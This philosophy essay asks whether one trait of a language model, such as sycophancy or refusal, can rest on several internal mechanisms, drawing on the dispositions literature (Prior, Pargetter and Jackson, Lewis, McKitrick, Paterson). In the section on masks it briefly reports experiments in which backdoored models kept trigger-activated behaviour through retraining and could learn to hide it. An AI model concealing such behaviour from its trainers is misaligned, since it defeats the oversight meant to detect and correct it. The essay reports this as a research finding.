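# Whether one trait of a neural network can rest on several mechanisms

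## What are dispositions, causal bases and model traits?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under a certain condition. Fragility, solubility and a short temper are examples. The causal basis of a disposition is the property that causes the response, which in a fragile glass is roughly the bonding between its molecules. Philosophers have argued for decades about how dispositions relate to their causal bases. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new case for that debate. People who study these models say they have traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal (turning down harmful requests), and some look inside the networks for the parts responsible. The idea of a disposition doesn't guarantee that one trait comes from one set of parts, though that is natural to expect.

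### The fragile glass

When someone strikes a fragile glass and it breaks, the blow is the stimulus and the breaking is the manifestation. A glass can be fragile even if it is never struck and never breaks. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) also counts background conditions such as temperature and gravity among the circumstances of a manifestation. Similarly, the stimulus for a chatbot usually includes much more than the user's last sentence.

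A glass in a well-stuffed box would survive being struck, yet most people would still call it fragile, and they pack it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists this among the standard counterexamples to the analysis that a fragile thing is simply one that would break if struck. The packing is a mask, a condition that stops a basis from producing the manifestation while leaving the basis in place.

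A mask can also be inside the object. McKitrick describes a glass with internal supports that keep it from breaking, and she considers it still fragile. The philosopher Sungho Choi denies that an object can have a disposition if its internal structure would always keep that disposition from manifesting, though many critics disagree. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), an essay on Aristotle's notion of character as it applies to language models, describes 2024 experiments on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The behaviour could survive several kinds of further training, and one kind could teach a model to hide it. It is arguable whether a model that has learned to hide the behaviour still has the trait, just as it is arguable whether the glass with supports is fragile. If the basis remains, though, the behaviour may return once something removes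 the mask.

### Two definitions of a causal basis

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued that every disposition has a causal basis, that the two are distinct, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. They defined the causal basis as the property or complex of properties that, together with the stimulus, is sufficient for the manifestation and brings it about. This definition covers what they called "surefire" dispositions, where, for example, a blow and an object's bonding together guarantee that the object breaks.

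Their definition has a second clause for dispositions that involve chance, which requires the basis and the stimulus to suffice only for the *chance* of the manifestation. If a loaded die comes up six on half its throws, the lead inside counts as the basis because it makes the chance of a six one half, even though it does not guarantee a six on any given throw. Probabilistic cases are the normal ones for language models, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them aside on the ground that deterministic cases are hard enough.

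*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) addresses a different problem, which is that some stimuli destroy the disposition they would otherwise trigger. For example, a live wire may be guarded by a fast circuit-breaker that cuts the current when somebody touches the wire, before enough has flowed to kill. The wire was still live until it was touched. Lewis therefore defines a causal basis by what would happen if the object kept the relevant property for long enough. The basis is an intrinsic property *B*, meaning one that the object has regardless of its surroundings. If the object underwent the stimulus and kept *B* until the process was complete, the stimulus and *B* would together cause the response, and *B* would be the object's entire contribution to causing it.

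The 1982 paper expressly says that it does not argue that the basis must be intrinsic. Lewis defended this requirement with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to annoy because he has a very large brother. The disposition that makes Willie dangerous to annoy belongs to his brother. A language model can be in Willie's position. If it flatters users only because the company deploying it has written "be flattering" into its standing instructions, the model's own disposition is to follow those instructions.

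Both definitions also require sufficiency, which is a hard standard to meet in a network because no single component produces a sentence alone. Naming a handful of components as the basis of a trait means treating the rest of the network as background. This is reasonable, and people do the same with the glass, but where they draw the line between basis and background can affect how many bases a trait seems to have.

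### Must the basis be categorical?

A categorical property, such as shape or microstructure, is one whose definition does not mention how the object that has it would behave. A tile's squareness is categorical, but its fragility is a disposition, because calling the tile fragile describes how it would behave. Philosophers often speak of "categorical bases", as if the basis of a disposition had to be categorical.

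Neither definition requires the basis to be non-dispositional. Each identifies the basis by its causal role, and another disposition could fill that role. McKitrick quotes David Armstrong's remark that to talk of molecular bonding is to talk of what bonded things are disposed to do. Even shape is disputed, since Hugh Mellor held that being triangular is a matter of what result a correct count of the corners would give. Lewis avoided the phrase "categorical basis" because he wanted to leave open whether a disposition is identical to its basis. Anyone who said it was, while calling the basis categorical, would be saying that a disposition is a non-dispositional property.

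A single weight in a neural network is a number, which is about as categorical as a property can be. But a mechanism is a set of parts that together turn a kind of input into a kind of output, so when we call something a mechanism, we already describe its parts by what they do. Citing a mechanism as the basis of a trait therefore explains one disposition partly by others. Both definitions allow this, and most explanations of model behaviour take this form.

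### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling step draws one token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the computation runs again. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that govern this computation. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same across conversations. Activations are the values the network computes from a particular input using its weights.

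Lewis noted that a struck glass bends and fills with shock waves before it breaks. Those states are part of the breaking, whereas the glass's bonding was there before the blow. A neural network's activations are like the shock waves, and its weights are like the bonding. A pattern of activations that accompanies flattery is therefore indirect evidence about the basis of sycophancy, rather than the basis itself.

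The computation passes through a stack of layers. The residual stream, a list of numbers for each position in the text, connects them. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it for later layers to use. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and the other components in each layer work on one position at a time.

A direction is a line in the space of a layer's activations. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over text that shows a behaviour and subtracting the average over text that does not. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model generates text, to test whether the behaviour increases or decreases. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies these methods to 53 traits from four domains, including elementary teaching and how clinicians talk to patients.

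Evidence from steering needs careful interpretation, because an intervention can produce a familiar effect through an unusual process. In Lewis's example, a man who hates styrofoam hears the squeak whenever someone strikes a styrofoam dish, and he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks, but not through the process by which fragile things ordinarily break. Similarly, when researchers add a direction to a model's activations and the model starts to flatter, they learn that activity along that direction can produce flattery, but not yet whether the model's everyday flattery arises that way.

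In ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a part of the network, such as an attention head or a direction, to see what depends on it. But networks can have backup mechanisms, which take over part of a task when another mechanism is out of action, so if an ablation changes nothing, a backup may have taken over. Lewis allowed for a similar case, in which a glass that is struck would lose one basis for its fragility and instantly gain another, so that it would still break, but in a different way.

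A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called latents, often correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out, however, that finding a feature labelled "honesty" does not show that it plays the right causal role, or that it does so outside familiar contexts.

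### A trait as a probabilistic disposition

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a trait as a particular score *s* on a measure of a model's responses. Each context *c* comes from a distribution of inputs *d*, and the model assigns a probability *p*(*r* | *c*) to each possible response *r*. The measure *m* is a function that turns a collection of context-response pairs into a score. For truthfulness, the score could be the percentage of questions answered truthfully. Because contexts and responses both vary by chance, the score varies too, and a model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation of its scores from *s* is small. In their first experiment, Ward and colleagues asked several models samples of 100 yes-or-no questions, counted the answers hostile to gay and transgender people, and repeated the sampling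 100 times. Of the models tested, which included GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 had the lowest and least variable scores.

This can easily be read as an account of a disposition. The stimulus is an input from *d*, the manifestation is a response of the kind that *m* counts, and the bearer is the trained weights. The probabilistic clause of 1982 then fits almost exactly, since the weights and the context together fix the probabilities, and a random draw determines the response. The weights also fit Lewis's view that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. Two copies of a model's weights, run in the same way, give the same probabilities for the same context, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

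The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a close counterpart, in which an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. The standard objection is that nobody knows how to weigh the infinitely many cases against each other. For a language model, the distribution *d* sets the weighting by stipulation, so a different *d* may give a different trait. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts and found no single ranking that held across all five. On a scale where 1 means the same order everywhere, agreement between contexts ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise.

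Prompts can affect a model's answers more than its weights do. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) combined five models with five personas, such as a Taoist and a utilitarian, and had the models judge how well one another's answers fitted a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. This is not evidence against dispositions in the weights, because if the weights are the bearer, the persona prompt is part of the stimulus and the readiness to take on a persona is another disposition. But it does mean that "this model is kind" is incomplete unless we specify under which prompts.

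A worse problem is that a score may not measure the trait it is named after. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some items run in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A person who agrees with one tends to disagree with the other, but models that scored high on one kind of item tended to score high on the other too. A bias towards one end of the scale, whatever the item said, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. This bias is itself a disposition, though a much less interesting one than neuroticism.

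Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied what models do when they carry out tasks with tools, rather than how they answer questionnaires. From 27,803 records of such work by 80 models, they computed 318 features of behaviour and wording, and subtracted the estimated effects of the task and of the software around the model. They kept only the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent from task to task, and different enough between models. This is better evidence for traits in the weights than a questionnaire gives, although the last test excludes any tendency that every model shares equally. Such a tendency could still be a disposition, just as fragility is a disposition that all ordinary glasses share.

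None of these measurements identifies a trait's causal basis. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave internal states out of their definition, which is useful here because the definition then fits any mechanism that might produce a trait. A model could get the same sycophancy score from one mechanism active in every flattering reply, or from two, one that makes it agree with users' mistakes and another that makes it praise their poems. Philosophers already accept that different things can share a disposition but have different bases for it, as a wine glass and an eggshell do with fragility. McKitrick adds in passing that a single thing can have more than one causal basis for the same disposition. The remaining questions are whether one trait can have several bases in one set of weights and, if it can, what would make it one trait.

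## Why did Prior, Pargetter and Jackson separate a disposition from its basis?

Prior and colleagues argued in 1982 that a glass's fragility is a different property from the bonding that makes the glass break. This is their distinctness thesis. They also argued that every disposition has a basis (the causal thesis) and that the disposition itself causes nothing (the impotence thesis). The distinctness thesis matters most for language models. If a trait were identical to its mechanism, one trait could not have two mechanisms, because both would be identical to the trait and therefore to each other.

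### Every disposition has a basis

In McKitrick's reconstruction, the argument for the causal thesis begins with a deterministic world, in which the laws of nature and the state of things at one time determine everything that happens later. To call an unknocked glass fragile is to say that it would break a moment after a knock. To check this, we consider the possible situation most like the actual one except that somebody knocks the glass. The same laws hold there, and they determine whether the glass breaks. The glass is fragile only if it breaks in that situation, in which case some earlier condition was sufficient for the breaking and caused it. The glass's contribution to that condition is the causal basis of its fragility.

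Prior and colleagues meant the thesis to cover every possible disposition, including those that involve irreducible chance. In those cases the basis only has to determine how likely the manifestation is, as the lead in a loaded die does.

McKitrick finds several gaps in the deterministic half of the argument. Prior and colleagues described determinism as the view that sufficiently similar repetitions lead to the same result. But one event could follow another every time without anything causing it, so the argument needs the stronger premise that every event has a cause. The argument also leaves open that the sufficient condition lies entirely outside the glass, or that the basis is just the disposition itself. McKitrick takes this last possibility seriously because physicists describe an electron's charge by what the electron does to other particles, and they know of no inner structure that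 would explain it. Charge may therefore be a "bare" disposition, one with no basis distinct from itself.

These gaps matter little for a trained network. Anyone who has the weights can follow the calculation from the prompt to the probabilities, so sycophancy could not lack a causal basis in the way that charge might. However, the causal thesis requires only that some property or combination of properties be the basis, and the complete set of weights would qualify. Experiments would have to show whether a trait has a smaller basis, such as a few attention heads.

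### The basis is not the disposition

The first argument for the distinctness thesis relies on the variety of fragile things:

1. One fragile object breaks because of its molecular bonding, α, and another because of its crystalline structure, β.
2. Suppose that a disposition is identical to its causal basis. Then fragility is the property of having α, and it is also the property of having β.
3. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so having α is the same property as having β.
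4. But these are different properties.
5. So fragility is not identical to its causal basis.

McKitrick replies that this argument refutes only the view that fragility is identical to its basis in every object. A disposition could be bare, and so its own basis, in some objects and rest on a separate structure in others.

The argument also requires that not all fragile things have the same structure. Prior and colleagues had a second argument for the case in which they do. It uses Saul Kripke's notion of a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since somebody else could have invented them. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they do so in every possible situation in which that thing exists. Suppose that everything fragile actually has α. There could still have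 been fragile things without α, since it is contingent which structure makes things break. In that situation, fragility and having α would be different properties. If "fragility" and "having α" are both rigid, they must be different properties in the actual world too.

McKitrick objects that even if α might not have been the basis of fragility, and so might not have caused the breaking, it does not follow that something could be fragile and lack α. Assuming that it could presupposes that fragility and α are different properties, which the argument was meant to prove. This objection is strong against anyone who uses the argument to rule out bare dispositions, but it is weaker for fragility, because we have independent reason to think that things with many different structures could break.

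David Armstrong resisted the second argument at a different point. He held that brittleness is by definition the property that plays a certain causal role, and that a microstructure in fact plays it, so brittleness is that microstructure. He called this identity contingent because if another property had played the role, brittleness would have been that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this exposes his view to the argument from rigid designation. He can escape if "brittleness", like "the inventor of bifocals", refers to different things in different possible situations. But then the word should also refer to one property in a wine glass and another in an eggshell, and it would no longer name anything that the two have in common. John Heil accepts something close to this and denies that there is one property of fragility.

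Prior and colleagues also argued that an object might have α and yet not be fragile, because some other structure inside it "swamps" the effect of α. McKitrick answers that the object may still be fragile, with its fragility masked. If it isn't fragile, then α was never the whole basis, because Prior and colleagues' definition requires the basis and the blow to be enough together to cause the breaking. The same choice applies to a model in which one mechanism promotes flattery and another always cancels its effect. Either the model has a masked disposition to flatter, or the first mechanism alone is not a basis for flattery.

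Two separately trained networks almost always have different weights, so the first step of the argument from different materials is trivially true of them if a basis is a list of numbers. But it is a substantial claim if a basis is a mechanism, because different weights could carry out the same computation. The argument from rigid designation is easier to apply to networks because it needs only a possibility. If a sycophantic model *could* have worked differently, sycophancy is not identical to the mechanism that the model happens to have. Both arguments compare different objects or different possible situations, so neither considers two bases in one object at one time.

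### A property of having some property

If fragility is not the bonding, we need another account of what it is. Prior and Jackson later argued that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some property or other that plays a given causal role. McKitrick compares it with being coloured. A thing is coloured by having some colour or other, such as red or blue, and in the same way a thing is fragile by having some structure or other that would make it break. She states the account roughly as follows, where *D* is the disposition, *M* the manifestation and *C* the circumstances:

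*x* has *D* if and only if *x* has some property *P* that would cause *x* to give *M* in *C*.

The philosopher Ned Block's example of a drinks machine, which McKitrick borrows, shows how much this kind of description leaves out. The machine sells a Coke for ten cents and takes only nickels and dimes. In its first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and puts the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Being in the first state means having some inner property that makes the machine respond to coins in this way. Metal gears and springs could provide that property, as could wooden levers and pulleys.

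The second-order view explains how a wine glass and an eggshell can share a disposition despite having different structures. It would also explain how two models could both be sycophantic even if they computed their flattering replies differently.

### Could each instance be identical to its basis?

Stephen Mumford accepted that fragility in general is not identical to any one structure, but in 1998 he defended a narrower identity. Philosophers distinguish a *type*, here a property that many objects can share, from a *token* or instance, which is one object's having that property. Armstrong identified types with types, while Mumford identified only tokens with tokens, so that this vase's fragility is its having α and that eggshell's fragility is its having some other structure. A researcher who says that refusal in one model *is* a certain direction, but allows that another model may refuse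 by other means, holds Mumford's position.

Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, sets out Mumford's main argument. The concept of a disposition includes its occupying a certain causal role. According to science, an object's structure occupies that role. So the object's disposition is its structure.

The philosopher Helen Steward suggested to Owens that the argument uses "the occupant of the role" in two senses. We know from science that the bonding itself plays the role. But the concept of fragility implies only that a fragile thing has *some* property that plays the role, and having some such property is the second-order property. Owens thinks Mumford can answer this, because when we call a vase fragile we describe how it behaves under the laws of our world, and under those laws a particular property plays the role. Whether "fragility" names that property or the second-order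 one then depends mostly on intuitions about what the word means.

Owens himself objects that two things can fill one role without being identical. Suppose Mr Smith keeps the accounts of ACME Electricals as a partner in Smith & Jones Accountancy. Both he and his firm can be called ACME's account keeper, although he is not identical to the firm and nobody does the work twice. Similarly, a disposition and its structure could both fill one causal role if they were closely related in some way other than identity.

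Prior had already objected to this kind of view in 1985. She said it was unclear what a "property instance" could be if an object's instance of one property could also be its instance of a different property. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the argument from rigid designation may apply to instances too, as Kripke's original argument about minds and brains did. This vase's fragility might have rested on a different structure, so it seems not to be identical to the vase's having α. Mumford disagrees but, according to the encyclopedia, says little to support his position.

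McKitrick raises a further problem about causes for the view that an instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its basis. Suppose a package weighing 21 pounds sets off a scale that detects anything over 20. If the package's weighing over 20 pounds is the same instance as its weighing 21, then so is its weighing under 30. Its weighing under 30 pounds would then have set off the scale, which is absurd. The view also fits badly with an object that has two bases for one disposition, because one instance cannot be identical to two different things.

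### Does the disposition cause anything?

The impotence thesis follows from the first two theses if we also assume that no event has two sufficient conditions that are both operative. By the causal thesis, fragility has a basis which, together with the blow, is sufficient for the breaking. There is then, in a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes from the 1982 paper, "nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". By the distinctness thesis, fragility is one of those other properties, so it plays no part in causing the breaking. Prior and colleagues acknowledged that they were making this assumption. They allowed that fragility, given the blow, is also sufficient for the breaking, but they classed it as an inoperative condition.

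Others have reached the same conclusion from the meaning of disposition words, though their argument is easier to answer than the one from overdetermination. In a play by Molière, a character explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This explanation seems true by definition, and some philosophers infer that it cannot report a cause. McKitrick replies that how we describe a cause doesn't change what it does. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause. Similarly, sunlight causes sunburn even though a burn from anything else wouldn't count as sunburn.

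McKitrick answers that one sufficient property does not exclude another. When the 21-pound package sets off the scale, both its weighing 21 pounds and its weighing over 20 pounds seem to be causes. A crimson cape that provokes a bull is also red and coloured, and there is no obvious way to single out one of these properties as the cause. She adds that our suspicion of overdetermination comes from cases in which separate events coincide, whereas a disposition and its basis are closely connected properties of the same object. Her later paper *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?* (2005) compares several accounts of causal relevance and concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible ones.

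The ban on overdetermination can also be challenged. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, points out that when one big rock breaks a window, its eastern and western halves would each have been enough. The halves reach the window together because ordinary forces hold the rock in one piece, so no conspiracy is needed. Overdetermination of this kind is everywhere. Schaffer also argues that each overdetermining event is itself a cause. If two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same instant, we can predict and explain the shattering from either throw alone, and blame either vandal. If he is right, the disposition can be a cause of the breaking even though the basis is sufficient for it.

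Bernstein (2016), in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, argues that distinguishing harmless from coincidental kinds of overdetermination removes very little of the problem. *Overdetermination and Causal Connections* (2025) tries to draw this distinction more precisely. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and somebody shows it something scarlet, the scarlet and the red are each sufficient for the peck, and this overdetermination is harmless. The fact that being scarlet guarantees being red is not enough to explain why, because it also holds in cases where the causes act separately. Suppose one sniper has orders to shoot on seeing a scarlet flag and another on seeing a red flag. If somebody waves a scarlet flag, two bullets reach the victim by separate routes. The paper concludes that overdetermination is harmless when the causes have no *independent* connections to the effect.

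A glass's fragility can cause it to break only through the bonding of its molecules, so counting both as causes does not commit us to two independent causes. Two mechanisms in one network that work through separate parts, each sufficient for the same reply, are more like two snipers who each fire a fatal shot. Such mechanisms are possible, but anyone who claims that they exist needs evidence for the second one, just as a detective needs evidence for a second gunman. The presumption against a second mechanism is weaker in networks than in murder cases, because networks can have backup mechanisms.

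Lewis had a different reason for doubting that dispositions are causes. He thought a disposition was "too disjunctive" to occupy a causal role, since having it amounts to having any one of several bases. McKitrick answers that this is true of some dispositions and not of others. Chemicals with different structures relieve pain in humans, but opiates form a natural class because they all bind to the same receptors in the brain. Things that provoke an animal, however, may do so by their colour, smell or movement, and it is hard to see these as one natural property that could appear in a causal law. The impotence thesis may therefore be false of some dispositions. Rejecting it does not require rejecting the distinctness thesis, so someone who thinks that sycophancy causes flattering replies can still deny that it is identical to any mechanism.

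### Explaining without causing

Even if dispositions cause nothing, we can still explain events by citing them. Jackson held that a glass's fragility is relevant to its breaking although it does not cause the breaking. In a passage that McKitrick quotes, he says that when we mention fragility, we convey that the glass broke because of its nature and not because of some peculiarity in the way somebody struck it.

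Jackson and Philip Pettit developed this into the idea of a *program explanation* in 1990. A higher-order property "programs" for an effect when its presence ensures that some lower-level property exists to cause the effect. They compared this to a computer program, which ensures that the machine's physical states will produce a result but doesn't itself produce it. An explanation that cites fragility is less specific than a description of the bonding, but it applies to every fragile thing, whatever its structure.

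Explanations that cite a model's traits can work in the same way. If we are told that a model agreed with a user's false claim because it is sycophantic, we learn that the agreement came from a standing tendency and not from an oddity in that prompt, so we can expect similar replies in other conversations. We do not learn which mechanism produced the reply, or whether the same one will produce the next. We may not need to know this to predict the model's behavior, but someone who wants to remove the trait has to change the mechanisms it rests on. If there are two, disabling one may leave much of the sycophancy in place.

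## Can one object have two bases for the same disposition at once?

Prior and colleagues' arguments leave open whether a single glass could be fragile because of two structures at once. J. L. Mackie had already described such a case in 1973, using a piece of cloth. In 2021 Niall Paterson used such cases to argue against token identity, Mumford's view that each instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its basis.

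### Mackie's cloth

When a cloth soaks up water, some of the water goes into the fibres and some stays in the gaps between them. Mackie concluded that the cloth's absorbency has two bases, the molecular structure of the fibres and the larger structure created by spinning and weaving them.

McKitrick's account of dispositions allows an object to have two bases for the same disposition, because more than one of its properties could cause the manifestation. If an object has properties *P* and *Q*, and either would cause the manifestation, then both are bases. Her own example is rather artificial. A glass that has *P* also has the property of having *P* or *Q*, and she suggests that both might be bases of its fragility. Mackie's example is more convincing because neither of his two structures logically follows from the other.

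The cloth also shows that the number of bases can depend on how we describe the manifestation. If absorbency means taking up some water, the cloth has two bases, because the fibres would be enough without the gaps and the gaps would be enough even if the fibres were waterproof. But suppose absorbency means taking up half a litre, and each structure can hold only a quarter. Then neither is enough alone, and the cloth has one basis made of two parts.

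### Distinct, variable and plural realisation

Paterson's term for the familiar case of the wine glass and the eggshell, two objects with one disposition and different bases, is *distinct realisation*.

In *variable realisation*, one object keeps a disposition while the basis for it changes over time. Paterson imagines a vial of poison, DEATH₁, that gradually decomposes into another poison, DEATH₂, so the vial is deadly throughout. A model that stays sycophantic through further training might be a real example, since training changes the weights.

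Variable realisation is only a weak objection to token identity. Defenders of token identity can say that the vial's deadliness on Monday is one instance and its deadliness on Friday is another, each identical to the poison present on that day. Paterson supports them with a thought experiment about a pill. If a chemist removes the poison DEATH₁ from the pill, it stops being deadly, and if she later adds DEATH₂, it becomes deadly again. We would naturally say that the pill loses one instance of deadliness and gains another. The same should hold if she swaps the poisons in a single step.

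In *plural realisation*, one object has two or more bases for the same disposition at once, so specifying when each instance occurs doesn't help. Plural realisation is whole if each basis suffices alone and partial if none does. Paterson's example of the partial kind is a cigarette lighter's disposition to ignite, which requires the fuel, the flint and the sparker to work together. His examples of the whole kind are the cloth and cigarette smoke, which contains many chemicals that damage the lungs.

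McKitrick's discussion of causes makes the distinction more exact. She suggests that a property can cause an effect only if it belongs to a *minimally sufficient set*, a set of properties that is enough for the effect, given the laws of nature, and has no smaller subset that is also enough. An effect may have more than one such set. The lighter's fuel, flint and sparker all belong to the same set, whereas two chemicals in smoke that would each damage the lungs belong to different sets.

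The test is known to count some things as causes that are not. A refrigerator may have the odd property of cooling if it hums. This property and the hum together guarantee cooling, so the hum passes the test even though it doesn't cause the cooling. McKitrick therefore treats membership of a minimally sufficient set only as a necessary condition for being a cause, and looks for further conditions.

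Partial plural realisation is very common, and it is little evidence of how many mechanisms a trait has. By the 1982 definition, the lighter's basis is the whole complex. The fuel is not itself a basis, because the fuel and the stimulus together are not sufficient for ignition. If a model's flattery depends on three attention heads that must all work together, the heads are likewise three parts of one mechanism. Whole plural realisation is the interesting case, though the bases need not be completely separate. The gaps in the cloth depend on the fibres around them, and two mechanisms in a network may rely on the same early layers.

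Chance complicates the distinction. Suppose that a model has two mechanisms, each of which would make it flatter a user half the time if the other were absent, and that they work independently. Together they produce flattery with a probability of

1 − (½ × ½) = ¾.

The probabilistic clause of 1982 would require one mechanism alone to fix a chance of three quarters, and neither does. A disposition to flatter exactly three quarters of the time is therefore only partially plural, though a disposition to flatter at least half the time is wholly plural. If a trait is a particular score, as it is for Ward and colleagues, partial realisation is the more likely verdict whenever two mechanisms both add to the score.

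### Two poisons in one vial

Paterson's method for constructing cases of whole plural realisation is to take two objects that share a disposition but have different bases, and combine those bases in one object. For example, we can combine a vial of DEATH₁ and a vial of DEATH₂ into a single vial containing a lethal dose of each.

To argue that this is a problem for token identity, he needs a rule for when two property instances are really one. He proposes that they are one if they belong to the same object at the same time and have the same *token causal role*, which is the set of causal contributions that this particular instance could make. The argument then reduces token identity to absurdity:

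1. The vial's deadliness and its containing DEATH₁ exist at the same time and have the same token causal role. So they are the same instance.
2. The vial's deadliness and its containing DEATH₂ also exist at the same time and have the same token causal role. So they are the same instance too.
3. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so the vial's containing DEATH₁ is the same instance as its containing DEATH₂.
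4. But DEATH₁ and DEATH₂ are different chemicals, and containing one is not the same as containing the other.

This applies the 1982 argument from different materials to a single vial. Mumford had moved from a claim about types to one about tokens to escape that argument, and Paterson concludes that the move does not help.

The premises are harder to satisfy than they look. If the two poisons had the same token causal role, they would be one instance under Paterson's rule regardless of deadliness, so the contradiction would be a problem for the rule. If their roles differ, as those of any two real chemicals would, at least one of the first two steps is false. In a note on the corresponding argument about types, Paterson acknowledges that the roles of two bases may not match perfectly, but he assumes that suitable properties exist.

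This doesn't rescue token identity, because another of Paterson's examples provides a better argument against it. Jones is perfectly resistant to DEATH₁, and Smith is perfectly resistant to DEATH₂. Both drink from the vial and die, Jones from DEATH₂ and Smith from DEATH₁. If the vial's deadliness is a cause at all, it contributes to both deaths, while each poison contributes to only one. The deadliness therefore has a wider causal role than either poison and is identical to neither. Anyone who agrees with Prior and colleagues that dispositions cause nothing will reject this argument, but they have already rejected token identity.

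Paterson calls the vial's deadliness *disjunctively realised*, because some of its manifestations are due to one basis alone and some to the other alone. This is possible because the two bases have different masks. Jones's resistance masks DEATH₁ but does not affect DEATH₂.

### Is the basis both poisons together?

Paterson introduced Jones and Smith to answer the natural reply that the vial's deadliness is identical to its containing both DEATH₁ and DEATH₂. He holds that a conjunction of two properties contributes to an effect only if each property does. If a door opens for anything red, for example, a red ball's roundness does nothing to open it, so it is wrong to credit the combination of round and red. Similarly, Jones is immune to DEATH₁, so it played no part in his death, and by Paterson's principle the vial's containing both poisons did not kill him.

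People sometimes say that an army won a battle even if one battalion never fired a shot. A defender of the conjunction could say that the vial's contents killed Jones in the same loose sense. But then the claim doesn't identify what caused his death, and we talk about causal bases in order to identify causes. Also, if a chemist filters out the DEATH₁, the vial no longer contains both poisons but is still deadly.

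A disjunction fits the two deaths better, since the vial contains DEATH₁ *or* DEATH₂ whichever poison kills. Paterson objects that the disjunction seems to add nothing to what each poison does separately, but McKitrick's defence of some disjunctive causes shows that this is disputable. Paterson also objects that anyone who accepts disjunctive instances could have accepted disjunctive types from the start. Elasticity could then be the property of having either polymer chains, like a rubber band, or an atomic lattice, like a metal rod, and there would have been no need to retreat to tokens.

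Paterson allows that the deadliness of a vial may belong to the two chemicals in it and not to the mixture, in which case nothing has two bases. He doubts that this works for a belief with two bases, because the person, not some part of the person, holds the belief. Traits of language models are more like beliefs in this respect. An attention head may help to produce flattering text, but the whole model produces the reply.

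### Is the vial deadly twice over?

Alternatively, the vial could have two instances of the same disposition, one identical to its containing DEATH₁ and the other to its containing DEATH₂. Armstrong calls this *piling*. Most philosophers are reluctant to accept it, much as they would be reluctant to say that an apple is red twice over.

Paterson argues that piling is impossible here if the instances of deadliness are identical to the chemicals. Whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it. The two instances of deadliness are of the same type, so the two chemical instances should be too, but the chemicals are of different types.

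This argument is weak. Token identity holds that one instance can belong to two types, a dispositional type and a chemical type. A cat and a dog are different types of animal, but both are pets. In the same way, the two chemical instances could differ in chemical type while both being instances of deadliness. Defenders of token identity can therefore still appeal to piling, provided they accept that one vial can have two instances of deadliness. Such doubling seems less strange for a vial containing two lethal doses than for an apple. The vial would still have one general disposition, deadliness, and two bases for it.

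### One disposition or two?

The most serious reply is that the vial has two *different* dispositions, each with its own basis. If so, plural realisation is an illusion created by calling both "deadly".

Paterson's answer relies on the premise that the manifestation alone determines which disposition a thing has. Flammability differs from elasticity because flammable things burn and elastic things stretch and spring back. He then describes a vial containing several strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that all produce the same toxin. Bacteria can resist antibiotics by, for instance, pumping the drug out, neutralising it or changing the sites where it binds. An antibiotic might therefore stop one strain and not another, even though they cause exactly the same illness. The strains have different masks but the same manifestation, so by Paterson's premise they are bases of one deadly disposition.

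If we also distinguish dispositions by their stimulus, the premise is false. Paterson foresees this objection and replies that someone who divides dispositions more finely within one vial should also divide them more finely between objects. Rubber and metal would then have different kinds of elasticity, and there would be no reason to retreat to tokens. This is a fair reply to Mumford, but it abandons the claim that one disposition has two bases in one object. Paterson's case against the retreat can survive on either way of counting dispositions, but whether plural realisation exists depends on which one we use.

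### Does the stimulus count?

On the standard view, a disposition is defined by its stimulus and its manifestation together, so fragility is roughly the disposition to break when struck. The philosopher Barbara Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, argues that the manifestation alone is enough. For her, a fragile vase is one that can easily break. Ordinary words support her view. "Fragile", for example, comes from the Latin verb for breaking and doesn't specify a stimulus. Fragile objects also break in response to many different stimuli. A glass may break when dropped or when a soprano sings near it, old parchment when touched, and an old chair when moved to a warmer room.

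If we counted every such stimulus separately, fragility would divide into many dispositions. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that even with a single kind of stimulus, no finite list of conditionals captures the disposition if the stimulus is a quantity that can vary, such as force. Someone who individuates dispositions by conditionals must then either accept infinitely many dispositions or explain why infinitely many conditionals belong to one. E. J. Lowe held that every power has just one fundamental type of manifestation.

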